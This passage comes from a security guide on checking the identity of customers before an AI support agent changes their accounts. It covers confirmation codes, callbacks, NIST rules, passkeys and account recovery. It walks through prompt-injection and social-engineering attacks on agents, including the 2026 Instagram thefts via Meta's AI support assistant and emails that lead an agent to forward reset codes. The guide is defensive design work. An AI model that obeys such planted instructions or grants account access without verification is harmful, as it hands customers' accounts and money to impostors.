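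An impostor can encourage that mistake by describing a new email address as the correction of a typing error. In the monthly example, if the model labelled one in ten false requests as routine, the company would lose about $2,000 a month, more than the cost of checking the sensitive requests. Ordinary software can avoid this by assigning the group according to the action the agent is about to take. Any attempt to edit the email address on a record then counts as a change to contact details, however the message describes it. The model may move a request to a stricter group but not a weaker one.

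## Confirming a request through a contact already on file

Before the agent changes a customer's bank account, phone number or password, the company needs evidence from outside the message that the customer made the request. It can get this through a contact on file, which is an address or phone number it recorded before the request arrived. The company uses that contact to describe the request to the customer, and acts only if the customer confirms it. An impostor who can write to the support inbox but can't read the customer's messages can't reply.

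### The procedure

Ordinary software should carry out these steps:

1. Find the customer's record by a unique key, such as the customer number. Stop if the lookup returns no record or several.
2. Take the contact from that record. Ignore every address and phone number in the message, including one that the writer calls her new number.
3. Store the exact change requested, with the record number and an expiry time a few minutes away.
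4. Generate a random single-use code or link for that change and send it to the contact, with a description of what it will authorise.
5. Compare the customer's answer with the stored code, count wrong answers and cancel the code after a few of them.
6. Make the stored change if the code is correct and still valid. Otherwise change nothing.

An AI agent can easily get the second step wrong. If the tool that sends codes accepts any address, the model may enter one from the email. A safer tool accepts only a record number and a choice between the contacts on that record, so the model cannot enter any other address.

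The code must authorise only the stored change. Otherwise an impostor could ask for something harmless, wait for the customer to confirm it and then use the confirmation to redirect her refunds. If the writer alters any part of the request, even one digit of an account number, the software should cancel the old code and send a new one.

A confirmation link should open a page that describes the change and has a button to approve it. Some mail filters open links automatically to check for malware, so if opening the link were enough to approve the change, a filter could approve it before anyone had read it.

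In a callback, an employee phones the number on file, describes the change and asks whether the customer requested it. If the customer doesn't answer, the request remains unconfirmed. The brokerage firms that released money after failing to reach the customer broke this rule. The company must also place the call itself, because callers can forge the number that a phone line receives. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that many automated phone lines accept a caller whose number matches the one on the account.

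While the agent waits, it can tell the writer that, if the details match an account, it has sent a confirmation request. It should use the same wording for customers and strangers, and it shouldn't show part of the phone number as a hint.

### Confirming Maria Lopez's new bank account

The message signed "Maria Lopez" asks the supplier to pay future refunds into a new bank account. Suppose it comes from the address on her record and passes DMARC. The software finds her record, stores the new account number and texts the mobile number she gave when she became a customer. The text says someone has asked to send her refunds to the account ending in 8207, gives a six-digit code and asks her to call the supplier if the request isn't hers.

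If Lopez wrote the email, she recognises the request and enters the code on the supplier's website. If an intruder in her mailbox wrote it, the text message reaches her instead of the intruder, so the refunds keep going to her old account and she learns that someone is impersonating her.

A correct code shows that whoever entered it could read texts sent to that number or got the code from someone who could. The supplier infers that this person is Lopez because she provided the number. The inference is weaker if the number belongs to a shared office phone or if nobody ever checked that it was hers.

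### When an impostor can confirm the request

Four problems can let an impostor through, and they affect the routes differently.

| Problem | Code sent by email | Code sent by text | Callback to the phone on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor controls the mailbox | Fails | Works | Works |
| An impostor has hijacked the phone number | Works | Fails | Fails, unless the employee notices something odd |
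| The customer passes on the code | Fails | Fails | There is no code to pass on, but an impostor may have coached her to say yes |
| An impostor has already replaced the contact | Fails if the address was replaced | Fails if the number was replaced | Fails if the number was replaced |

Confirming requests by phone protects against an intruder in the customer's mailbox only if the intruder can't use the mailbox to change the phone number. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show an agent that sends a code to the customer's email address before it changes her phone number. An intruder could use that code to confirm the change and then receive every later code sent by text. A new phone number must therefore be confirmed through the old phone or another route that doesn't depend on the mailbox.

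In a SIM swap, an impostor gets the phone company to move someone else's number to a SIM card the impostor holds. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* lists bribing phone company staff to do this among the older ways of stealing valuable usernames. The supplier still sees a correct code. For a large payment, it can require confirmation from both the mailbox and the phone, so that an impostor has to control both. But this also blocks customers who have lost access to one of them, and a thief with Lopez's unlocked phone would probably have access to both.

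An impostor can also ask Lopez for the code. After asking the agent to change her bank account, they might phone her, pose as the supplier's refunds department and say they need the code to release her money. The description in the text gives her a chance to notice the mismatch, but only if she reads more than the digits. With a link, she would have to approve the change herself or forward the whole message, which gives her more chances to read what the link does.

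An AI agent can give away its own company's codes too. Companies often register their accounts with outside services under the support address, so password-reset codes for those accounts arrive in the inbox that the agent reads. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack in which an email, apparently from such a service, tells the agent what to do with the next message from that sender. The attacker then requests a password reset, and the agent passes on the code. A company can prevent this by registering those accounts under an address whose inbox the agent can't read.

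### The Instagram thefts of April and May 2026

If a company sends the confirmation to an address supplied by the person making the request, a thief can take over someone else's account, as happened on Instagram between 17 April and 31 May 2026. Meta had built an AI-assisted recovery tool, High Touch Support, for people locked out of their accounts.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a video, posted on Telegram by pro-Iran hackers, that shows the method. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset, then opened a chat with Meta's AI support assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which allowed the attacker to set a new password. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*, TechCrunch verified that the inbox in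 the video had received the code.

The code that the attacker in the video had to enter proved only that they could read their own mailbox, though the step may have looked like an identity check. The location requirement added little protection, since anyone with a VPN could meet it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) notes that Meta had promoted its recognition of familiar devices and locations when it announced the assistant in December 2025.

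#### The chatbot and the separate code path

Press reports described the chatbot as central to the thefts. In the first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers said they had asked the chatbot to change the email address on an account and it had done so. In Reuters' analysis, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, security experts said attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset accounts without verifying identity, which the experts classed as prompt injection.

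Meta described the fault differently in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. It maintained that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed the missing address check on a bug in "a separate code path".

The video shows a code and a newly linked address, while Meta mentions only a reset link. The two accounts are compatible if the chatbot passed the request to recovery software that failed to check the address. The chatbot would then have complied, as the hackers said, and the missing check would have been outside the chatbot, as Meta said. Meta hasn't published enough about the system to confirm this.

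The attacker in the video made an ordinary request that a real owner might also make, so "prompt injection" is a poor description of the attack. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift gave a better one when he told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Whichever component was at fault, the software that sends a reset link should refuse any address not already on the account.

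#### How many accounts, and whether two-factor authentication protected them

SecurityWeek explains that Meta reached its total of 20,225 people by counting users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta calls the total an upper bound. The same article says "at least 20,225", as does *this week in security*, but only an upper bound fits Meta's admission that the total may include genuine owners.

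The count leaves out every account with two-factor authentication, so it is an upper bound only if that protection held. Sources disagree about whether it did:

| Source | Claim about accounts with two-factor authentication |
|---|---|
| Meta | An intruder with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned it on |
| The hackers, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity | The method failed against them |
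| Engadget, in a correction of 10 June | Attackers triggered password resets but did not take the accounts |
| Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee | One of her accounts was hacked despite having it |

Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* includes Wong's claim and concludes that the attack bypassed two-factor authentication. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, suggests that changing the email address let the hackers complete the two-factor check. Tangermann may have confused the code for linking a new address with the separate code needed to log in.

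Two-factor authentication probably worked. Meta had an interest in saying so, but the hackers were advertising their method and had no obvious reason to invent a limit to it. Wong's account could have been taken in some other way, but nobody has published a technical explanation, so her case remains a possible exception.

#### When the thefts stopped

The start and end dates of the thefts are also unclear. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March, weeks before the start date Meta gives. Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on 31 May, the day it discovered the thefts. But The Next Web reports that more users lost their accounts on 2 June, after a Meta spokesman had declared the problem fixed. According to Android Authority, hackers claimed that Meta had only removed a button and that they could still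 reach the tool with scripts. Some of the late reports may reflect passwords changed earlier or Meta's own forced resets. The hackers also had stolen usernames to sell, which may have given them a reason to exaggerate their access.

The accounts reported stolen included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. The dormant Obama White House account was also reported stolen, though Meta disputed that hackers had used this method there. The hackers also targeted short usernames because collectors pay for them. They claimed to have taken names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

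Meta made the affected users pass a security check and choose new passwords. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta promises to have a working address check in place before the tool returns and to review similar recovery systems across its products. Meta told users on 12 June that it had fixed the bug (*Notice of security incident*, 2026).

ClassActionU, a website that recruits plaintiffs, has invited affected users to join a possible class action. This advertisement is not evidence of a lawsuit, and no regulator appears to have published findings on the thefts.

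### Guessing the code

An impostor who can't read Lopez's texts can still guess the code. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the impostor gets only five guesses, the chance of success is 5 in a million, which is safe enough for almost any purpose.

Suppose that the impostor can keep requesting new codes and gets five guesses at each. The chance of missing one code is 1 − 0.000005. The chance of missing all of 1,000 codes is that number multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance of guessing at least one is:

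1 − (1 − 0.000005)^1000 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

The impostor's chance has risen a thousandfold, to about 1 in 200, although no single code ever allowed more than five guesses.

| Guesses | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 at one six-digit code | 0.0005% |
| 5 at each of 1,000 fresh six-digit codes | 0.5% |
| 5,000 at one six-digit code that never changes | 0.5% |
| 5 at each of 1,000 fresh four-digit codes | 39% |

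#### How the limits failed in Intigriti's tests

De Ceukelaire found two ways to get more guesses than a company intended. The agent that asked for an emailed code before changing a phone number stopped him after a few wrong answers. When he added a comment to the email address, the trick described earlier, he got three more guesses at the same customer's code. Each new variant of the address could give him another three guesses.

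The other method was to switch channels. A company may limit guesses correctly in its chat but not count them on its automated phone line, so a caller can hang up and start again. Some phone lines accept short answers instead of a code. In one case that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire mention, the tester took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values.

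Generating a new code for each attempt does little to stop an impostor from guessing correctly, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that it makes rewriting the address futile. After 5,000 guesses, the chance of success is about 0.5 per cent whether the code changes every time or never. A difference appears only with far more guesses. An impostor needs 500,000 for an even chance against a fixed code and about 693,000 against codes that keep changing. New codes also alert the customer, because each one arrives in a text, and Lopez is likely to call the supplier long before the thousandth.

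#### What the software should count

The software should count wrong answers against the customer's record number and keep one total across email, chat and phone, because the record number stays the same when someone rewrites an address or calls the phone line. Issuing a new code should not reset the total.

Even with a daily limit of three codes and five guesses at each, an impostor gets 5,475 guesses in a year, which gives a chance of about 0.5 per cent of guessing a code correctly. The company should also set a longer-term limit, after which an employee takes over. When an account reaches that limit, the software should block only confirmation by code and leave the rest of the account working. Otherwise anyone who knew Lopez's customer number could lock her out by entering wrong codes on purpose.

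Per-customer limits don't stop an impostor who doesn't care whose account they get into. If the impostor made five guesses at one code for each of the supplier's 200,000 customers in the earlier example, the million guesses would give them a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one account without exceeding any customer's limit. To catch this, the company has to monitor the total number of codes sent and wrong answers received, and slow down or suspend the service when either jumps.

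### Changing the contact details themselves

An impostor who replaces the contact on file can pass later checks and lock out the owner. This happened to social media users before companies used AI for account recovery. In a letter to Meta published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2024), state attorneys general quote a Facebook user who tried to recover a hacked account. The intruder had changed the email address, and the user's phone number was no longer on the account.

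Confirmation through the existing contact is the first protection, but it can fail in any of the ways already described. A notice and a waiting period give the customer time to undo a false change:

1. When someone confirms a change of contact, the software records the new contact but does not yet use it for codes.
2. It sends a notice to every contact that was on the record before the change. The notice says which type of contact is changing, without showing the new one, and explains how to stop the change.
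3. During the waiting period, codes continue to go to the old contact. If the customer can't use it, sensitive requests go to an employee.
4. If nobody objects, the new contact takes over at the end of the period. The software keeps the old one for a while longer so that it can send warnings there.

In the earlier example, an impostor replaced Lopez's phone number and asked for her refunds a week later. With a 14-day waiting period, the code for the refund request would go to her old phone, and she would already have received a notice about the new number by text and email. With a five-day period, the code would go to the impostor. An impostor who knows the length of the period can wait for it to end, so the protection depends on the customer seeing the notice in time. A company can estimate how long that takes by measuring how soon customers respond to genuine notices.

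The software should store when each contact was added and how the company verified it. Otherwise, a number that an impostor added the day before would count as "on file". Changes made by employees or through a customer portal need the same notice and waiting period, or impostors will use whichever route lacks them.

Waiting periods also inconvenience honest customers. People often change a number because they have lost their phone, so a notice sent to the old number reaches nobody, or reaches a stranger if the phone company has reassigned it. That is a reason to send the notice to every contact on the record and to leave account details out of it. While Lopez waits, the supplier can let her place orders as usual and delay only the requests an impostor would want, such as redirecting refunds.

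If Lopez is moving her account away from a mailbox that an intruder controls, the intruder will receive the notice and may object to stop the change. An objection should therefore freeze the contact details and send the case to an employee, without automatically restoring the old details. The employee will then need a way to identify Lopez that relies on neither the old contact nor the new one. Employees will also need such a method for customers who have lost both their phone and their mailbox.

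## Choosing among sign-in, passkeys, knowledge questions, documents and human checks

Codes and callbacks work only if the customer still controls a phone or mailbox the company already has on file. The company can also ask her to sign in to its website, answer a question about her account, show an identity document or speak to an employee.

| Method | What it proves | Impostor it stops | How it fails | Burden on customers |
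|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with a password | The person knows the account's password | Someone who knows only her name and orders | Reused, guessed or phished passwords | Low, until she forgets it |
| Sign-in with a passkey | The person can use a device that holds the account's key | Also someone with a fake sign-in page | A stolen unlocked device, or an easier way in | Low after set-up |
| Knowledge question | The person has learned the answer | A stranger who has done no research | Public, leaked or guessable answers | Moderate, since people forget |
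| Document and face check | The person resembles the photo on a document that looks genuine | Someone with no document to show | Forgeries, generated video, namesakes | High |
| Caller ID or voice recognition | The call shows a known number, or the voice resembles a recording | A careless caller | Forged numbers and cloned voices | Very low |
| An employee's judgement | The person has convinced the employee | A clumsy impostor | Persuasion, haste or bribery | Moderate |

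### NIST's rules for each method

The US government's position is in SP 800-63-4, the edition of its identity guidelines that NIST published in 2025. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set the rules for authentication. They distinguish three kinds of evidence, called factors: something a person knows, has or is. They also define three authentication assurance levels:

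- AAL1 requires one factor, such as a password.
- AAL2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. The organisation must also offer a method that resists phishing.
- AAL3 requires two factors, one of which is a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its hardware.

A companion volume, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), covers identity proofing, establishing who someone is before giving them an account. It has three levels of its own, and the highest requires a face-to-face session with a trained employee. A supplier that opened Maria Lopez's account from a web form has done no identity proofing. A sign-in can show that she is the person who opened the account, but not that her name is Maria Lopez.

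The guidelines bind only US federal agencies, so an office supplier can use a method that NIST forbids, although privacy law may restrict it. In the guidelines, "SHALL" marks a requirement. The table quotes the two volumes and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web edition of the chapter on individual methods.

| Method | NIST's wording | What an agency may do |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email | "Email SHALL NOT be used for out-of-band authentication" | Email a code to confirm a new address or recover an account, but not as a factor for signing in |
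| Code sent by text or phone call | "Use of the PSTN for out-of-band verification is restricted" (the PSTN is the public telephone network) | Use it if it explains the risk, offers an unrestricted alternative and plans for a replacement |
| Password | "Passwords are not phishing-resistant" | Use one alone only at AAL1, with at least 15 characters |
| Cryptographic key, such as a passkey | "phishing-resistant if it meets the additional requirements" | Use it at AAL2, or at AAL3 if nobody can copy the key |
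| Knowledge question | "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification" | Use it as one signal in detecting fraud |
| Face or fingerprint | "SHALL only be used as part of multi-factor authentication" | Use it together with a device the person holds |
| Voice | "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used" | Nothing, when authenticating an existing user |
| Account recovery | "SHALL cause a notification to be sent to the subscriber" | Restore access only if it also notifies the account holder |

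The two volumes differ slightly on voiceprints. The one on identity proofing still lists them among the characteristics an organisation may compare when someone opens an account. Temoshok and colleagues don't include a name match or a DMARC pass among the permitted methods at any level.

NIST bars emailed codes because an intruder may need only a password to open the mailbox, and someone could intercept or reroute the message. By this standard, an emailed code is too weak even for a customer's order history, but the supplier may reasonably accept that risk for a delivery date.

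### How a signed-in session ties a request to an account

Suppose the agent answers the Lopez message by asking her to sign in to the supplier's website and enter her new bank account there. The website then works like this:

1. Lopez signs in, and the server checks her password and second factor against her record.
2. The server generates a long random number, called a session secret, and stores it with her record number. It sends the secret to her browser, usually in a small file called a cookie.
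3. Her browser returns the secret with every request she makes.
4. The server looks up the secret, finds her record number and applies the request to that record only.

The server never uses a name to find the record. If another customer signs in and types "I am Maria Lopez" into a form, the server still changes the signed-in customer's own record. To change Lopez's record, an impostor would have to sign in as her or steal her session secret. Temoshok and colleagues require that secret to contain at least 64 random bits, which makes it infeasible to guess, and to stop working when she logs out.

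Signing in doesn't show that Lopez wrote the email. If an impostor wrote it and the website copied the account number from it into the form, she might approve the change without noticing that the number isn't hers. The agent should discard the number and let her type her own. Its reply should also tell her to visit the website as usual, without including a sign-in link, because customers who expect such links are easier to deceive with fake ones.

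A session can also stay open after the customer leaves. She may leave a shared computer signed in, or malicious software may copy the session secret. For AAL2, Temoshok and colleagues recommend ending a session after 24 hours, or after an hour without activity. A bank account change needs a fresh sign-in even within those limits.

Some agents hold an access token, a credential that lets software act for a customer who has signed in. The token may keep working after the customer leaves, so NIST forbids treating it as a sign that the customer is present. If a customer named Lopez signs in on Monday and an email in her name arrives on Tuesday, Monday's token is not evidence of who sent the email.

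### How a passkey resists phishing

A password or a texted code works for anyone who has it. An impostor can set up a copy of the supplier's sign-in page, wait for Lopez to enter the password and code, and immediately use them on the real site.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that Lopez's phone or computer creates for one website. The website stores the public key with her record, and the private key stays with her. She signs in as follows:

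1. The website sends her browser a challenge, a random number it has not used before.
2. The browser tells her device which domain it is connected to, and the device looks for a key created for that domain.
3. Lopez unlocks the key with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge with the private key, and the website verifies the signature with the public key.

If an impostor lures Lopez to supplier-refunds.example instead of the real site, supplier.example, the false site can pass on a challenge from the real one. But her device has no key for the false address, so it signs nothing, even if Lopez doesn't notice that the address is wrong. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", and does not count any code a person types in as phishing-resistant.

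Passkeys have other advantages over passwords. The customer can't reuse one on another site, and a thief who copies the supplier's database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything.

Passkeys can fail in other ways. Someone who has Lopez's phone and knows its PIN can sign in as her. Many passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, so someone who breaks into that account may obtain a copy, and Temoshok and colleagues exclude synchronised keys from AAL3 for this reason. An impostor can also phone Lopez, claim to be from the supplier's refunds department and persuade her to sign in and enter the impostor's bank account number herself. The website can make this harder by showing her the new account number, warning her that the supplier never asks for such changes by phone, and asking for a second passkey signature to approve the change.

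A more common weakness is probably that the organisation accepts a less secure sign-in method alongside the passkey. AAL2 requires an organisation to offer a phishing-resistant method but doesn't require customers to use it. If the supplier also accepts a password and a texted code for Lopez's account, an impostor can phish those instead.

### Why knowledge questions fail

A knowledge question asks for something the customer should know, such as her postcode, her last order or her first pet's name. Some answers are public, such as a pet's name she has posted on social media.

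Other answers can leak from companies that hold them. Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, obtained many by asking companies for a consenting person's data. The replies included dozens of recent purchases, several years of rail journeys and ten digits of her payment card number. They used details from the first replies to strengthen their requests to other companies. An impostor could do the same, so a question that works today may stop working after a leak at a company the supplier has never dealt with.

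Some questions are also easy to guess. Suppose that the supplier asks which type of product a customer buys most often, and that the most common answers are right for 20 per cent of customers within the permitted number of tries. Suppose also that half the impostors already know the answer. The false acceptance rate is then:

50% + (50% × 20%) = 60%

The earlier example had 19,000 genuine requests and 1,000 from impostors. If 10 per cent of real customers forget the answer to a knowledge question and 60 per cent of impostors know it, 17,100 genuine requests and 600 false ones pass. The question turns away 1,900 real customers, and the share of false requests falls only from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 30 among those that pass.

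Harder questions work better. Some of the companies Pavur and Knerr contacted asked which shop the customer had last visited or when she had opened her account, and the researchers' deliberately weak impostor could not answer. NIST still forbids using such questions to verify identity, and says that even knowing a US Social Security number is not evidence of identity. The supplier can follow NIST by treating a wrong answer as a reason for suspicion, without letting a right answer unlock anything.

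### Document and face checks

In a remote document check, the customer usually photographs an identity document and then her own face. Software or an employee checks whether the document is authentic, whether its details are correct and whether the two faces match. An emailed photograph of a document is much weaker evidence, because anyone with a copy can send it.

Even a genuine document can belong to the wrong person. The supplier in the earlier example has about ten customers called Maria Lopez. Any of them could show a real passport and pass a face check, but that would prove only that she is a Maria Lopez. The supplier needs another detail on the customer's record to compare with the document, such as a date of birth. Without one, it can't connect the document to the account.

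NIST's limits for face matching differ greatly depending on whether an impostor tries to fool the camera. The software may accept no more than 1 in 10,000 strangers who make no attempt to look like the customer. For people who do try to fool the camera, for instance with a mask or a photograph, the success rate in tests must be below 7 per cent, a limit about 700 times as high. A company can learn little about its actual risk from the first limit, because people who attack its accounts will try to fool the software.

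An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed generated video directly into the software, which NIST calls an injection attack. A test that looks for masks and screens in front of the lens may miss it. NIST recommends checking the camera and the device as well, but doesn't require this.

If employees compare the faces, NIST requires the organisation to train them on realistic cases, such as relatives and twins, and to test them every year.

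Document checks place a high burden on customers. Some have no suitable document, some have changed their name, and some don't want a supplier to keep a copy of their passport. NIST requires organisations to offer an alternative when they use biometrics for authentication. European regulators, as described earlier, generally consider copies of identity documents inappropriate. A document check is therefore hard to justify for an office supplier's routine requests, though it may suit a bank that already holds a verified photograph.

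### Caller ID and voice recognition

Caller ID can help a company to find a likely record, but it doesn't authenticate the caller, who may have forged the number.

A familiar voice is also weak evidence. An employee who has spoken to Lopez twice in a year has little to compare the voice with, and an impostor may use software to imitate her voice.

Automated voice recognition compares the caller with a stored recording. NIST's ban applies even to systems that perform well in tests. A company that already uses voice recognition can keep it as a fraud signal, treating it like a knowledge question. A mismatch may trigger a further check, but the company should not skip a check because the voice matches.

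### Whether employees do better

An employee can notice when a caller hesitates over her own name or a polite customer suddenly becomes aggressive. But impostors have been persuading employees since long before companies used AI agents.

Pavur and Knerr tested this in 2019 with the right of access under the GDPR. Knerr agreed to play the victim, and Pavur wrote to about 150 organisations in her name from a new Gmail account, without forging any headers. He started with only her name, email addresses and phone numbers, the sort of details that are public or easy to guess. The letter asked for all her data, mentioned the one-month deadline and offered to provide identity documents only through a secure online portal, which many companies didn't have.

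According to IAPP's *Researcher reveals issues with companies enforcing GDPR*, 83 of the organisations said they held data about her. Pavur and Knerr report these results for the organisations that had her data:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Sent sensitive data without verifying the sender | About 25% |
| Asked for proof that an impostor could easily steal or forge | 15% |
| Asked for proof beyond this impostor's reach | About 40% |
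| Wrongly said they held no data | 5% |
| Deleted her account, mistaking the request for one to erase data | 3% |

About 20 organisations therefore gave her data to a stranger. One disclosed her full Social Security number. Another, a security firm, disclosed her passwords from previous leaks, which still worked on at least ten accounts, including one at an online bank.

Some employees asked for strong proof of identity and then settled for less. A large gaming company wanted the account holder to log in, but released her data when the person writing in her name said she had forgotten the password. A British rail company asked for a copy of her passport but accepted a postmarked envelope instead. Several organisations accepted a bank statement with everything except her name and address blacked out.

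The test used one victim, whom the attacker knew well, and mostly British and American organisations that were not chosen systematically. It is also seven years old and began about a year after the GDPR took effect, when many companies were new to such requests, so its percentages are not estimates of how staff behave now. The negotiations are more useful because they show how a sound rule fails when an employee can waive it.

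In *GDPR* (2020), another study of access requests, 51 organisations asked for no other proof of identity if the request came from the email address the customer had used to sign up. That rule would have stopped the requests from Pavur's Gmail account, but it doesn't stop requests with a forged From address unless the company also checks DMARC. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) reviewed four studies of such impersonation and concluded that organisations still used weak authentication. It notes that the attacks succeeded where data protection officers, the employees responsible for privacy, checked identity.

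The same problem can arise at help desks that restore access to accounts. Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers can deceive help desk employees, and that a dishonest employee may collude with an attacker.

None of these studies compares employees with AI agents facing the same impostors, so they can't establish which is better. They show that passing a doubtful request to an employee doesn't verify the requester's identity by itself. The employee needs a fixed procedure and software that blocks the requested change until the procedure is complete. Exceptions should require a second employee's approval, so an impostor has to persuade two people.

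### Recovering an account when every contact is lost

Temoshok and colleagues call account recovery "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms". Organisations have few ways to authenticate someone who has lost their usual means of signing in, and they often choose a cheap one to save on call-centre costs. An impostor can claim to have lost everything and go straight to that method.

Suppose that a passkey sign-in lets through 0.01 per cent of impostors, a texted code 1 per cent and recovery by an employee 10 per cent. An impostor who tries all three, with independent chances of success, gets in with this probability:

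1 − (0.9999 × 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 10.9%

A perfect passkey would leave the total at 10.9 per cent. Halving the failure rate of the employee's check would reduce it to about 6 per cent. These rates are invented, but the total is always at least as high as the weakest route's rate.

For an account that uses AAL2, NIST accepts three forms of recovery:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one the customer saved on paper and one the organisation sends her;
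- one recovery code together with a factor she still has, such as her password;
- a repeat of the identity proofing, if the organisation did any when she opened the account.

A recovery code can also go to a trusted person the customer named in advance. So while Lopez still has access, the supplier should ask her for a second contact and offer her a recovery code to print.

If she later loses both her phone and her mailbox, an employee could follow this procedure:

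1. Freeze the contact details and the refund account, and open a recovery case. Restore nothing during the first conversation.
2. Ask for two separate pieces of evidence that were in place before the case began. These could be the printed code, a code posted to the address on file, a code sent to her trusted person or a passkey on another device.
3. If she has only one of these, use the bank account on her record. The supplier pays in two random amounts of 1 to 99 cents, and she reports both. A guess has a chance of 1 in 9,801, and she gets one try. NIST allows a similar test in identity proofing.
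4. Notify every old contact and wait 14 days, as for any other change of contact details.
5. Have a second employee review the evidence before the software accepts the new contacts. Keep the refund account frozen for a further period.

Some real customers will fail these checks. As explained earlier, a supplier that did no identity proofing can't fall back on a passport. It can open a new account for the customer, leave the old one frozen, and hold any money owed until the customer can prove their claim another way, such as through their bank. IDPro, an association for identity professionals, describes a similar policy at the discussion site Reddit, where a user who loses their password, second factors and backup codes also loses the account permanently. This is tolerable for an office supplier's order history, but a clinic or a pension fund can't abandon a customer this way and has to pay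 for stronger proofing at the start.

### Ranking the methods by request

General questions and internal routing need none of these methods, as long as the reply reveals nothing about an account. The table below therefore ranks the methods for disclosures and changes, strongest first. The studies tested different methods against different impostors, so the ranking is a judgement based on how each method fails. The last column assumes that the customer approves the exact change and that nobody has recently replaced the contact details or key involved.

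| Rank | Method | Disclosing account data | Changing money, contacts or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passkey sign-in | Enough | Enough, with a fresh signature |
| 2 | Password sign-in with a second factor outside the mailbox | Enough | Enough for most changes; add a callback for large payments |
| 3 | Callback to the phone on file | Enough | Enough, unless someone may have hijacked the number |
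| 4 | Code texted to the phone on file | Enough | Enough for small sums; add another method for large ones |
| 5 | Document and live face check | Enough only if the record holds matching details | Only as part of recovery, with a waiting period |
| 6 | Password sign-in alone | Enough for ordinary orders | Not enough |
| 7 | Code emailed to the address on file | Enough for ordinary orders | Not enough |
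| 8 | DMARC pass from the address on file | Minor details only, sent to that address | Not enough |
| 9 | Knowledge question | Not enough; a wrong answer is a warning | Not enough |
| 10 | Voice recognition or an employee's impression | Not enough; a mismatch is a warning | Not enough |
| 11 | Caller ID | Not enough; may help to find the record | Not enough |
| 12 | Name match | Not enough; may help to find the record | Not enough |

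## Keeping the identity decision in ordinary software

Whichever check a company chooses, its result has to reach the tools that read and change customer records. If the language model passes on the result, an impostor can bypass even a passkey or a callback by persuading the model that the check has already taken place. In a safer design, the model can suggest which customer is writing, but a separate verification service establishes it, and the tools take the customer's identity only from that service.

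### From the inbox to the reply

A message passes through these steps:

1. The mail gateway checks the message and records the results, for example in the Authentication-Results header. The standard for that header, Kucherawy (2019), in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, allows receiving software to use it for sorting and filtering.
2. Software opens a session, a record of what the company knows about this message. It looks for the customer by a unique key and stores any result as "claimed".
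3. If the customer passes a check, the verification service adds a verified customer ID to the session. This is her record number, together with the method, the time of the check and an expiry time.
4. Each tool reads that ID from the session. It ignores any customer ID that the model supplies.
5. Before a tool runs, a policy check compares the action with the level of verification.
6. Software chooses the address for the reply.

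The supplier could use four levels, based on the groups of requests described earlier:

| Level | Evidence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | General answers and internal routing |
| 1 | A DMARC pass from an address on one customer's record | Minor details, such as a delivery date |
| 2 | A sign-in, or a code sent to the phone on file | Order history and invoices |
| 3 | The customer's approval of this exact change | Changes to money, contact details or access |

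In pseudocode, the design looks like this:

```
LEVEL = {answer_question: 0, route_case: 0, delivery_date: 1,
         order_history: 2, change_refund_account: 3}

email_arrives(message):
    start a new session with claimed, verified and data_owner empty
    if our gateway recorded a DMARC pass
       and exactly one record has the From address:
        session.claimed  = that record's number
        session.verified = {id: session.claimed, level: 1,
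                            method: "sender address",
                            time: now, expires: in 10 minutes}

# The model can call the next four functions
propose_customer(number):
    if session.claimed is empty and one record has that number:
        session.claimed = number
    return "noted"

use_tool(action, details):
    need = LEVEL[action]
    v = session.verified, or empty if it has expired
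    if need == 0:
        return run(action, details)        # opens no customer record
    if v is empty or v.level < need
       or (need == 3 and v.approved != (action, details)):
        log the refusal
        return "refused: confirmation needed"
    session.data_owner = v.id
    return run(action, details, customer = v.id)

ask_customer(action, details):
    if session.claimed is set:
        store (session.claimed, action, details)
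        text a code for that request to the phone on file
    return "if the details match an account, we have sent a request"

reply(text):
    if session.data_owner is set:
        send text to the email address on that record
    else:
        send text to the From address

# Only the verification service can call this
code_correct(stored):
    session.verified = {id: stored.customer, level: LEVEL[stored.action],
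                        method: "code by text",
                        approved: (stored.action, stored.details),
                        time: now, expires: in 10 minutes}
    use_tool(stored.action, stored.details)
    clear session.verified
```

The `reply` function has no recipient field. Microsoft (2026) lists letting agents choose email recipients at run time as one of ten common misconfigurations, because an attacker can get such an agent to send internal data outside the company. The software can't reliably detect account data in the model's text, so once any tool has opened a customer's record, it treats the text as containing account data and sends replies only to the address on that record.

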